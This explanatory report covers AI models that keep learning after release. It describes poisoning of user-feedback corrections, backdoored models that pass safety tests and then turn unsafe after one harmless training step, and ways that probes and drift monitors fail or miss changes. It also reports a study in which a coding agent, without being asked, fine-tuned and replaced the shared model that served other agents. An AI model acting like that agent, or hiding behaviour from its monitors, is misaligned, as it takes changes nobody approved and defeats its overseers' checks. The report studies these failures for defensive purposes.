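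These results may be too optimistic for public feedback, where the attacker can be a real customer with a valid account. *SMSR* (2026) tested this harder case. Requiring a digital signature on each memory stopped every unsigned attack but did nothing against an attacker entitled to sign. A second layer of defence reduced that attacker's success from at least 93 percent to 37.8 percent, which is still high. Trusting established accounts more also delays fixes for faults that affect new users.

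Independent confirmation is probably the best protection against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. Before training on a rating, the company could ask the model the same question without the user's instructions and see whether the answer changes. If the model makes a false claim only when told to choose at random, the answers would differ and the company could discard the rating. The check requires an extra query for each rating, plus human time where the right answer is unclear. It would also reject ratings that report real faults if those faults appear only in long or unusual conversations. It would not stop an attacker who reports true errors or provokes a real incident, because those flags are correct.

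For those attacks, the company has to examine the correction as well as the flag. Noor and Jiang added a check that generates eight legitimate requests similar to the harmful one and tests whether a new rule would block them. In ten poisoned runs, the check narrowed nine broad rules and failed on one. It greatly reduced wrongful refusals but did not eliminate them. A team that edits weights could test a candidate model the same way, though it would need extra model calls for every correction.

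Collecting feedback into larger batches gives the attacker fewer chances to observe the results and gives reviewers time to notice forty accounts making the same claim. It also dilutes a single bad batch with other data. However, it leaves real faults uncorrected for longer. Batching alone is not enough, because the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needed only one round of training and clean data can make some poisoning attacks stronger.

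Outlier checks look for suspicious inputs or unusual changes in the model. Huang and colleagues had a language model screen jailbreaks before adding them to the detector's training data. It missed 10.3 percent of the poisoned jailbreaks and rejected 3.8 percent of the clean ones. At those rates, about two of 18 poisoned jailbreaks would get through, and the company would lose about 11 of 300 good ones. They got better results by replacing the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, which cut false flags on legal questions from 98 percent to zero. The researchers warn that their attack used fixed templates, and that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do better.

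Pawlak and colleagues saved a checkpoint before each batch, measured how much training changed the model's internal activity, and rolled back to the checkpoint if the change looked abnormal. This caught 80 percent of the simpler attacks and 60 percent of those that distorted only half the classes. With 8 percent of test batches poisoned, the overall accuracy they report implies that around half of the rollbacks for the simpler attacks, and more than two thirds for the others, would have discarded a clean batch.

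Certified bounds are the only defence here that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, but they require the attacker's share to stay below a known limit. Bose and colleagues also had to give up some ordinary performance for robustness, by adding noise or by restraining how far the data could move the model. Until someone extends their method to language models, an operator could apply it at most to a simple linear reward model that scores feedback. The operator would still need an account limit to keep the attacker's share within the bound.

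## Do earlier safety tests still hold, and how can each update be checked?

A safety test gives evidence about one checkpoint. After an update, the old result is still useful if the new model behaves much like the old one, but someone has to check that it does. A correction loop repeats this check, called the update gate, many times, so even a small weakness in it can cause a lot of damage over time.

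### Why a test result expires

If a model keeps learning from its users after release, the earlier test report describes a version that nobody uses any more. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shows how this could happen with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, often because they are security professionals with a good reason to ask. If updates reward whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and it gradually refuses less. Its original score on refusals is then no longer accurate, even though nobody has attacked it.

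Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. A company that updates often will therefore run a cheap set of tests after each update and the full set only occasionally, so it needs to know what the cheap tests can miss.

### Identical answers before an update, different answers after it

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that questioning a model, however thoroughly, can't guarantee how it will behave after its next update. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs (x, y), such as a question about making a bomb and an answer with usable instructions. Let V be the data for an update. They define two properties:

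- A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O.
- It is robustly aligned if it also stays aligned after one step of gradient descent on V, whatever the size of the step.

Under mild technical conditions, for every choice of O and V, static alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, even if V is harmless and unrelated to O. Black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can't distinguish a model that is only statically aligned from one that is also robustly aligned.

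A model with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x. In model A both weights are 1. In model B, w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. Both models return x for every input, so no question can distinguish them. Now train each for one step on the input 1 with a target of 0.9. The error is 0.1, and with a step size of 0.1 the rule is:

change in each weight = −0.1 × 0.1 × the other weight

Model A's weights both become 0.99, so it returns 0.98 for the input 1. In model B, w₁ hardly changes, but w₂ falls from 0.1 to 0, so the model returns 0 for every input.

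The proof does the same with matrices, inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers. They cancel in the output but not in the training step. With enough hidden units, someone can choose the matrix so that one harmless training step produces a forbidden answer they want. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

#### The experiments

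Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model to answer safely with its current weights but unsafely with the weights that one training step on 32 harmless instructions would produce. The table shows the percentage of Llama's responses to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, that were safe.

| | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
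|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| After one step on the same 32 instructions | 97.3 | 8.5 |
| After one step on other instructions from the same collection | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| After one step on instructions from another collection | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| After one step on school mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

One training step on the original 32 instructions also cut the fragile model's accuracy on trivia questions from 54.9 to 6.2 percent, because the researchers had trained it to give dishonest answers after an update. The method did not work with a much smaller training step.

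Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and their ordinary models barely changed. The clearest practical danger is that a company downloads an open model that someone has sabotaged, the model passes every test, and the company's first harmless correction sets off the hidden behaviour. Making a few trial updates and testing the results would help, but the mathematics problems in the table would not have revealed the fault.

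A team can still test the updated model itself. But the theorem implies that tests on the old checkpoint can't replace those tests, and that passing them doesn't show how the next correction will change the model.

### What narrow updates do to ordinary models

Models that nobody has sabotaged can also change in ways their trainers didn't intend. Bakman and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues, who found that overfitting a model to as few as ten harmless examples can make it comply with harmful requests. They also cite Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Chan gives an example from Jack Morris, who trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on a small collection of web text. This turned it back into something like a base model, which continues text instead of acting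 as an assistant.

These cases involve heavy training or unusual data, and one normal training step on harmless data did almost nothing to Bakman and colleagues' ordinary models. A small correction therefore probably won't remove a model's safety training, but a team can't rule that out based on the correction's subject, since Suresh and Hariharan found damaged refusals after editing plain facts. Even the checks for factual corrections should include harmful requests the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer.

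### When the detector stops working

Chan suggests that probes could be a cheap way to keep watch on a changing model, but an update can also upset the probes.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a failure of this kind. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the vectors that represent each comment, and then disturbed the embeddings to imitate an update. A disturbance of 1 to 2 percent reduced the classifier's AUC from about 85 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so someone monitoring confidence alone would have seen a mild decline. The classifier made 72 percent of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8.

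The figure of 1 to 2 percent is misleading. For random noise, it compares the disturbance in each coordinate with the length of the whole embedding, which is 1. Across 896 coordinates, noise of 0.02 in each adds up to a vector of length 0.02 × √896, or about 60 percent of the embedding's length. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they pushed all the embeddings in one shared direction. This is hard to explain, because such a push adds nearly the same amount to every score and should leave their order almost unchanged. They acknowledge that real updates may cause different drift. The study illustrates how a classifier can be confident and wrong, but it is poor evidence that tiny updates break detectors.

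#### Evidence from real updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, froze the probes, and then changed the models in twelve ways. Compressing the weights did little harm, lowering a probe's AUC by 5 points or more in at most 3.3 percent of cases. AUC fell by that much in 43 percent of cases after LoRA training, and in 54 percent after LoRA training on compressed weights. Probes for personal information failed most often. Retrained probes recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still in the model but the old probes no longer detected it reliably. Duan could usually repair the old probes without new labels by mapping the new model's activations back onto the old model's.

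A probe can also fail while its AUC looks fine, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the order stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold for a flag. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measured this on public models. In the worst case, when the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B replaced the original, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while AUC fell by less than 0.006. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, again with little change in AUC.

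The easiest repair is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the probe's threshold. This brought the false positive rate back to within about 2 percent of its target in all nine cases the researchers tried. But the stored prompts then need protection, because when ten of the 1,000 were harmful prompts chosen for their high scores, the reset probe caught fewer than 2 percent of harmful prompts.

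### Can edits and detectors make each other worse?

An edit might weaken the detector. Its wrong flags could then lead to worse edits, which would weaken it further. In the earlier example of a million outputs, the detector had a precision of 8.3 percent. If three updates in a row each doubled its false positive rate, its precision would fall to 1.1 percent, and about 99 of every 100 flags sent for correction would be wrong.

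Researchers have measured how new releases and fine-tuning affect detectors, but not how single edits like ROME's do. Safety training seems to be especially disruptive. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compared two short LoRA runs on the same model. The false positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset. A correction loop that responds to safety flags would do the more disruptive kind of training.

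A higher false positive rate necessarily lowers precision. The damage from training on bad flags is well documented in the simulated hospital models, but the evidence for language models is indirect and comes from how refusals spread. Nobody appears to have run the full loop of flagging and retraining and measured whether the results get worse with each round.

If an update makes the detector miss more faults, as the later Mistral update did, the loop receives fewer flags and slows down, leaving the faults in place. A detector that reads only the text of an answer isn't directly affected by changes in the model's internal activity. For a probe, which does read that activity, it is sensible to stop automatic edits after each update until someone has reset the threshold and measured how many known harmful examples the probe still catches.

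### The arithmetic of an update gate

Suppose a gate stops 95 percent of harmful updates and passes the other 5 percent by mistake. If 50 harmful updates reach it independently, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The risk over 50 updates may be lower than 92 percent, since most updates may be harmless. If one in ten is harmful, the risk reaches 92 percent after about 500 updates. A company that shipped a version every five hours, as Cursor can, would ship 500 in about 104 days.

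A gate can also work as designed and still let the model decline over many updates. If it accepts any loss of up to half a point against the previous version, forty updates could lower the score by 20 points. Each loss would also be hard to detect, because half a point on a 1,000-question test is only five answers, and chance alone can easily produce a difference that large.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers and in the differences between groups. If an update fixes 50 of a model's answers and breaks 50 others, its accuracy stays the same, but 100 people get a different answer. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in models that predict severe high blood sugar in young people with diabetes. Retraining on only the latest batch of patients made performance fluctuate more and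 widened the differences between groups, such as those defined by sex or family income. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions. A gate should therefore count the changed answers and report each group's score as well as the average.

Some checks don't require knowing the correct answer. For models that change, Chan suggests metamorphic testing, in which the tester alters an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the bank's model should give a message about a missing card the same label after someone rewords it. This check takes few enough resources to run on every update, but a model that gives both versions the same wrong label will pass.

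### Bio-creep

Drug regulators already knew that drugs could get gradually worse through a series of approvals. If a new drug only has to be not much worse than the current one, each approved drug can be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study the same problem in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, and use the drug researchers' term for it, bio-creep.

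In their framework, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens none by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, and each update to a diagnostic model raises the share of sick patients it detects by 0.1 points but lowers the share of healthy patients it correctly clears by 0.5 points. Every update meets the rule, but after 40 of them the share of sick patients detected has risen by 4 points and the share of healthy patients cleared has fallen by 20.

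Comparing each candidate with the original model instead of the latest one stops this. The first update would still pass, but the second would fail because it would be a full point below the original. However, a model that has improved by ten points could lose all ten and still pass, so it is safer to require that each candidate do well enough against both the original and the current version.

A fixed baseline doesn't stop lucky passes, though. If every test has the same chance of a mistake, enough harmful candidates will eventually produce one. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the gate as a long series of tests that share one budget for errors. The simplest budget shrinks with the square of the update number, k:

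chance of error allowed at update k = 5% × 6 / (π²k²)

The first update gets about 3 percent, the second 0.76 percent and the tenth 0.03 percent, and the total never exceeds 5 percent however many updates follow. The chance that any of the 50 harmful updates gets through is therefore at most 5 percent, instead of 92 percent. However, later candidates need stronger evidence to pass.

Feng and colleagues designed more flexible budgets, which can grow again after good approvals. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies that didn't control the total error. The budgeted policies kept bio-creep under control and still approved most of the useful updates. The researchers assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantee fails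 when these change, and looks for policies that can handle such changes.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Strong evidence requires many correct labels, and people have to supply them. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, reduces the number with a simple observation. When the old and new models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so that case can't make the new model any worse. If ρ is the share of inputs on which they disagree, and Δ is the rise in the error rate, then:

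|Δ| ≤ ρ

The method, called DISCERN, runs both models on live inputs and first counts how often they disagree, which requires no labels. Suppose the bank will tolerate a rise of 1 percentage point in errors. If the models almost certainly disagree on less than 1 percent of messages, the update passes, because the error rate couldn't rise by more than that even if the new model were wrong whenever they disagreed.

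If they disagree more often, people label a random sample of the disagreements. Say there are 300 among 10,000 messages, and staff label half of them. Only the new model is wrong in 40 cases, and only the old one in 35. Each labelled case stands for two, so the estimated rise in errors is:

(40 − 35) × 2 / 10,000 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

DISCERN puts a confidence interval around this estimate and updates it as labels arrive. The new model passes if the whole interval is below the tolerance, and an alarm is raised if the whole interval is above zero. The interval is valid at every moment, so staff can check it each day and stop the test as soon as either happens. With an ordinary test, stopping early like this would invalidate the stated error rate.

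#### What it costs in labels

The number of labels needed grows roughly with (ρ/ε)², where ε is the tolerance, and Balachandran proves that no method with the same guarantee can do much better. Labelling a random sample without looking for disagreements takes about 1/ρ times as many labels.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. More than half of the harmless updates passed without any labels. Harmless updates where the two models disagreed more needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. In the main tests, the method caught 98.6 percent of the updates that raised the error rate by 2 points or more, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs. Most of the pairs were simple classifiers. On the 70 pairs built from language models, which sorted reviews and news stories, it caught about 92 percent.

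The method can also allow a smaller error at each successive update over a model's lifetime. The number of labels needed depends on the logarithm of the permitted error, so the fiftieth update would need only about three times as many labels as the first.

#### What it can't guarantee

Balachandran's claim that this budget rules out bio-creep is true only in the sense that it makes false verdicts unlikely. A correct pass still allows a loss smaller than the tolerance, so forty of them, at just under half a point each, could add up to a loss of nearly 20 points. Running the same test against the original checkpoint would prevent this, but the two models will disagree more as updates accumulate, and the number of labels needed rises with the square of ρ. Cutting the tolerance to a tenth of its value would also help, but could require 100 times as many labels.

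The guarantee holds only if the cases to be labelled are chosen at random, and it fails if staff label a case because a user complained about it. Labels collected from flagged outputs therefore can't be used as evidence that an update is safe, and the team has to label a separate random sample.

DISCERN suits the bank's message sorter, which picks from a fixed list of labels. It doesn't cover a chatbot's free-form answers when a judge scores their quality, and two chatbots will word nearly every answer differently anyway. Because DISCERN measures average performance on ordinary traffic, it could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody has typed yet. When traffic changed in sudden bursts, the interval did not contain the true value in 15.9 percent of runs, against a target of 5 percent. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced this to 6.5 percent.

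### Can an auditor approve future versions in advance?

Outside auditors have less time than the company's own engineers. A thorough audit can take months, and the company may want to change its model before the audit ends. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask whether an auditor could approve a set of changes in advance. Their main example is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

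In their setting, the company supplies answers from its current model and describes the family of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap between the groups and looks for members of the family with the same gap. This is possible for any finite family. If the family can fit any pattern of labels, the auditor can't identify all the acceptable replacements, and for some such families can't reliably find even one.

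Yan and Zhang's earlier approach required the company to keep the model's answers on the audited cases unchanged, but Ajarra and Basu argue that this leaves almost no room to change the model. An auditor probably can't realistically approve a broad set of future edits in advance for a language model with billions of adjustable weights. The auditor would do better to check the company's gate and then test some of the versions that pass it.

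The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once a model has changed too much from the version that evaluators tested. It is hard to choose what to measure. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard measure of similarity between the models' internal activity never fell below 0.993 out of 1, but the update roughly tripled one probe's false positive rate. The fragile models in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* changed completely after only one training step. A small measured change is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same, although a large one is still a good reason to test again.

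### Staged release and rollback

No check catches every problem, so engineers can limit the harm by releasing an update in stages. In shadow testing, the new model processes real inputs, but users see only the old model's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the new model while engineers watch for problems. If they find none, they widen the release.

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and an update introduces a fault that affects one in 10,000. A full release would produce about 100 faulty conversations a day. A canary release to 1 percent of users would produce about one a day, with a 63 percent chance of at least one on the first day and a 95 percent chance within three days. If the next update arrives after only five hours, the chance of a faulty conversation appearing before then is about 19 percent, so very frequent updates leave too little time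 for a canary release to reveal rare faults. Somebody also has to recognise the fault, and OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update failed to catch the problem because users liked the update.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint has an advantage over making another correction, because the old test results apply again. Engineers have to restore each probe's old threshold along with the weights, because a threshold is set for a particular version of the model. They should also set aside any training data that the faulty version influenced, or the next round of retraining may bring the fault back.

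### When the tests leak into training

Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warn that a model which keeps learning may also learn from its tests. If testers send their questions through the live product, the conversations can end up in the next training set. The model may then learn to recognise formal or probing questions and respond to them more cautiously. Its scores would improve while its behaviour with ordinary users stayed the same or got worse.

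Keeping the test questions out of the training data doesn't fully solve this, because engineers also learn from the results. Suppose they train 20 equally good candidates, and chance moves each test score up or down by about one point. The highest scorer will land nearly two points above its true level on average. If they release that one and repeat the process with the same questions, they select for lucky scores every time.

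Fresh questions avoid both problems. Feng and colleagues use only data collected after a candidate has been proposed, and Balachandran recommends new traffic for each audit. But new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score may not reflect a change in the model. Bilionis and colleagues therefore tested on both the next batch of patients and a fixed group kept out of training.

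A simpler option for a team that has kept its original checkpoint is to use it as a fixed baseline. Each test runs the original, the current version and the candidate on the same new questions, so any change in difficulty between tests affects all three equally. This takes three times as much computation as testing the candidate alone, and people still have to label the new questions. A company with a five-hour update cycle might therefore do it only once a week and be ready to roll back several versions if the result is bad.

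## What record should a changing model leave behind?

Suppose a customer complains in December about an answer that the bank's message sorter gave in October, and the bank has edited the model forty times since. To investigate, the bank has to find out which weights produced the answer, which edits they already contained, which flag led to each edit, who approved it, and what the bank can still undo. The bank can't learn any of this by testing the current model. It needs an audit trail, which is a record of what changed in the model, when, why and on whose authority, protected against later alteration.

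*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar investigation at an imaginary bank. A customer follows a chatbot's advice about a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later say the product didn't suit the customer's income. Investigators need the model version, prompt templates, settings and approvals that were in force during the conversation. The paper says that in many real deployments this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

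### A sample entry for one edit

An entry for the edit that corrected the message about the missing card might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | Edit 412, 3 December 2026, 14:05 UTC |
| Model before | Checkpoint 411 and its hash |
| Model after | Checkpoint 412 and its hash |
| Flag | Customer complaint 20831, with the message, the answer "stolen cards" and the version that gave it (checkpoint 409) |
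| Confirmation | The reviewer who upheld the complaint, and the reason |
| Correction | "Deliveries", and the person who supplied it |
| Method and data | Fine-tuning settings, software version, random seed, and a hash of the training examples |
| Saved change | Where to find the difference between the two checkpoints |
| Gate results | Scores on rewordings, past corrections and unrelated messages, compared with checkpoint 411 and the original model |
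| Approval | Name, role, time, and any limits on where the bank may use the new version |
| Release | 1 percent of messages from 15:00 UTC |
| How to undo | Restore checkpoint 411 and its detector thresholds, then review all later edits |
| Previous entry | Hash of the entry for edit 411 |

A hash is a short value calculated from a file and used to identify it. In this example, checkpoint 409 gave the faulty answer, but the engineers edited checkpoint 411. One of the two edits in between might already have fixed the fault, so they should have tested the customer's message on checkpoint 411 before editing it.

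The bank also needs a separate log of individual answers, recording the checkpoint, system prompt and filter version behind each one. The edit record alone shows which versions existed but not which one the customer used. If the bank later withdraws edit 412, it should add a new entry to the edit record and leave the old one unchanged.

### Linking the entries with hashes

Changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives it a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, uses this property to protect the history of a model that updates itself in service:

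h₀ = Hash(W₀)

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ, hₜ₋₁, Hash(Bₜ))

- Wₜ is the set of weights after update t.
- hₜ₋₁ is the hash from the previous update.
- Bₜ is the batch of data used for the update.

If somebody alters the stored weights for the third update, h₃ no longer matches. Each later hash is calculated from the one before it, so those stop matching too. Nagaraj demonstrated this with a chain of ten updates. Adding 0.01 to the weights at the third update changed all eight hashes from that point on. An auditor who received the tenth hash when it was made can detect the alteration by recalculating the chain.

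That calculation requires the weights and data from every update, so a company that keeps only the hashes can't show which weights and data produced them. The auditor's copy of the latest hash also has to be outside the company's control.

An intact chain proves that the stored weights, data and order of updates haven't changed since the auditor received the last hash, but not that the first entry was true. If the bank started the chain with a different checkpoint from the one its testers had examined, every later hash would still be valid. The chain also can't establish that a flag was correct, that an edit was harmless, or that customers received the model in the record.

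Nagaraj's formula leaves out the time and the approver, though his design sends the time with the hash to a ledger that only accepts additions. Hashing the whole entry, as in the sample above, would protect the approval as well as the weights.

### Measuring how much behaviour has changed

A new hash shows that the weights are different but not whether the model behaves differently. To measure behaviour, Nagaraj uses a reference set, a fixed collection of inputs stored with the probabilities that the original model gave to each possible output. The company and an independent validator both hold a copy. After each update, the new model processes the same inputs, and the monitor compares its probabilities with those of the previous version using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

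KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the old probability of an output, q is the new one, and the sum covers all outputs. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. Suppose the bank's old model gave a message a 90 percent chance of belonging under deliveries and 10 percent under stolen cards, and the new model gives 80 and 20 percent. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 with natural logarithms.

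The distance between the old and new weights is a poor guide to behaviour, though it would be simpler to measure. When Nagaraj moved the weights of a small classifier by the same distance in two directions, one move caused about 2.3 times as much divergence as the other.

#### Logging only after enough change

To keep the log short, Nagaraj adds up the divergence from each update and writes an entry only when the total since the last entry passes a threshold. Over 500 steps, a model that didn't change produced no entries, a slowly changing one produced 29, and a quickly changing one produced 128.

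The total can badly understate steady drift, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. If the bank's model went from 90 to 80 percent in ten equal steps, the ten divergences would add up to about 0.004, compared with 0.037 for the same change made at once. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total doesn't measure distance from the original model. Another version of the rule largely avoids the problem by comparing the current model directly with the one at the last log entry. Also comparing the current model with the original would show the drift across all the entries.

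In a correction loop, the bank should record every edit, not only the larger changes. A good edit should barely affect the reference set, so it might never pass the divergence threshold. If the bank recorded only edits that passed, it would have no entry for that one when a customer complained. The threshold should be used to decide when to call in the validator or repeat the full safety tests.

Nagaraj proposes a running alarm for that decision:

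Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

Here, δₜ is the divergence from the latest update, and κ is the divergence expected from a normal update. If κ is 0.01 and updates start to produce a divergence of 0.03, C rises by 0.02 each time and reaches an alarm level of 0.1 after five updates. In Nagaraj's scheme, reaching a lower alarm level triggers 24 hours of shadow testing, and reaching a higher one requires a person to sign off.

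The tests used a classifier with only 24 weights and 80 reference inputs. They confirm that the mathematics works as expected but provide almost no evidence about the right thresholds for a language model.

### Changes that escape the monitor

Nagaraj also proves that this kind of monitoring always misses some changes. Let g(ΔW) be the divergence on the reference inputs after the weights change by ΔW, and let δ be the smallest divergence that the monitor can detect. With no change, g is zero. Because the output probabilities vary continuously with the weights, there must be some distance r such that:

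if ‖ΔW‖ < r, then g(ΔW) < δ

The monitor therefore misses every change smaller than r, whatever its direction. In a test with the detection limit set at 0.001, it missed all 20 changes of size 0.01 and caught all 20 of size 0.05. A more sensitive monitor would reduce r but could not bring it to zero.

The theorem gives no value of r for a large model, and it doesn't imply that the missed changes are harmful. Many would make no practical difference. But a change that hardly affects the reference inputs may affect other inputs more, and small changes can add up. Comparing outputs would also miss the fragility that Bakman and colleagues built into their models, which answered normally until the next training step.

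For these reasons, Nagaraj recommends that validators also inspect the weights directly from time to time. They can check that the served weights match the record and test them on inputs outside the reference set. Nagaraj suggests a simple rule for how often to do this:

inspections per month = fastest plausible undetected drift per month / largest acceptable drift

If undetected drift could reach 0.2 units a month and the validator will accept 1 unit, inspections should be at most five months apart. This rule is cautious because it assumes that all the drift goes in one direction. However, somebody has to estimate the rate of drift that the monitor can't detect, so the interval may be little better than a guess.

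### Recording decisions

Nagaraj's log entries contain a hash, a time and several measures of change. They would help the bank establish when its model began to behave differently, but not why somebody changed it or who agreed to the change. Ojewale and colleagues concentrate on those questions, and propose recording each approval, waiver and formal assurance as a separate entry with its reasons and scope.

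The record starts before a company makes its first edit. It identifies the base model and version, the licence, the intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible for the model in service. For fine-tuning, it links the new model to a particular version of the data and to the permission to use that data. If the company trains on human feedback, the record also covers how the feedback was collected and any reward model built from it. It includes test results and their known limitations. It also includes version histories for prompts, retrieval indexes and safety policies, since changing any of them can change an answer without changing the weights.

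Ojewale and colleagues' second scenario shows why investigators may need records of how people used a model. A clinic's assistant drafts notes after patients' visits, and the clinic later finds delays in following up abnormal test results. Reviewers need to know which version wrote the notes and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. A software vendor trained the assistant and the clinic configured it, so each holds part of the history. The researchers propose shared identifiers that would let the two connect their records.

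The paper also introduces an open-source Python library that adds such logging to common development tools. The library is good evidence that companies could keep these records, but the bank and clinic examples are invented, so they can't show how much the records would help in a real investigation.

Current practice appears to fall far short of this. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub and found that developers didn't log standard measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. The study covered only projects whose code or discussions already showed some concern for these subjects, so typical projects may well record less. An accompanying survey asked developers what to log, but only 22 replied, 0.8 percent of those contacted.

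### Changes that nobody approved

Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a correction loop that nobody designed. Irregular, a security company, ran a coding agent and a small application on the same open model. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language called kelp. At first, it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

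The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, and tools for training and deploying models. Although nobody had mentioned training, the agent decided that the model was causing the problem, fine-tuned it, and replaced the version that powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's code offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular also showed that such an update could make the model memorise sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another test, the update removed a refusal the model had learned. The services and agents all shared one model, so these changes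 affected all of them.

An agent could have permission to train models and deploy software even though nobody has approved this particular replacement. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all, and separately evaluating and approving the result. An audit trail can help enforce this if the serving software loads only checkpoints whose hashes have a matching approval. The agent must not be able to write that approval itself, or the trail would only record the unauthorised change afterwards.

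### Why deleting one edit may not bring back the old model

An investigation may conclude that one edit was a mistake. Even if the engineers saved the exact change, subtracting it from the weights can stop later edits from working as intended, because those edits were made to a model that included it.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the second edit repaired damage that the first had done to the output for (0.6,0.8). Suppose the engineers discover that the first flag was false and subtract only the first edit:

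[[0.36,0.48],[0.64,0.52]] − [[−1,0],[1,0]] = [[1.36,0.48],[−0.36,0.52]]

The key (1,0) now returns (1.36,−0.36) instead of (1,0), and (0.6,0.8) returns (1.2,0.2) instead of (0.6,0.8). The second edit was made to repair damage that no longer exists, so it now causes damage. Subtracting both edits would restore the original matrix.

Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, measured this kind of dependence in three language models with between 0.5 and 1.1 billion weights. Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and insulin in turn, using a method that finds the part of the weights associated with a concept and reduces it. For one copy of each model, Schessl calculated every change from the original weights. For the other, Schessl recalculated each change from the current weights. The difference between the two final copies was 61 to 71 percent of the total size of the edits.

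The order of the edits also mattered. Schessl erased the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from one model in both orders, then tested a fact about the Colosseum, which neither edit had targeted. The model gave each token of the right answer a typical probability of about 43 percent in one order and 0.15 percent in the other.

Schessl also reports that erased facts partly returned after later edits. In the smallest model, the typical probability of the erased Eiffel Tower answer rose from about 0.01 percent to 0.8 percent after two more erasures. The probability before any editing was about 95 percent, so the fact was still mostly gone. The study covers six concepts and one editing strength, which is too little to show how common such effects are, but it is good reason for a team to record the order of its edits and retest old deletions after new ones.

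#### Undoing an edit without the old weights

A team that has lost its old weights has a much harder problem. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) addresses the extreme case, in which an investigator has only the edited model and doesn't know which fact somebody changed. The paper aims to identify the edited answer and restore the original one.

In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reverse chosen edits and keep the rest. They assume that someone has already identified the bad ones. Their method takes the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix, where edits tend to concentrate, and learns how much to shrink individual entries within them. In a test with ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the repaired model agreed with the edited model on 74 percent of the corrections that were meant to stay, compared with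 21 percent when the strongest directions were removed altogether. Jiang and colleagues conclude that edits can be separated in this way when there are a moderate number of them, which gives little assurance for a model that has been edited thousands of times.

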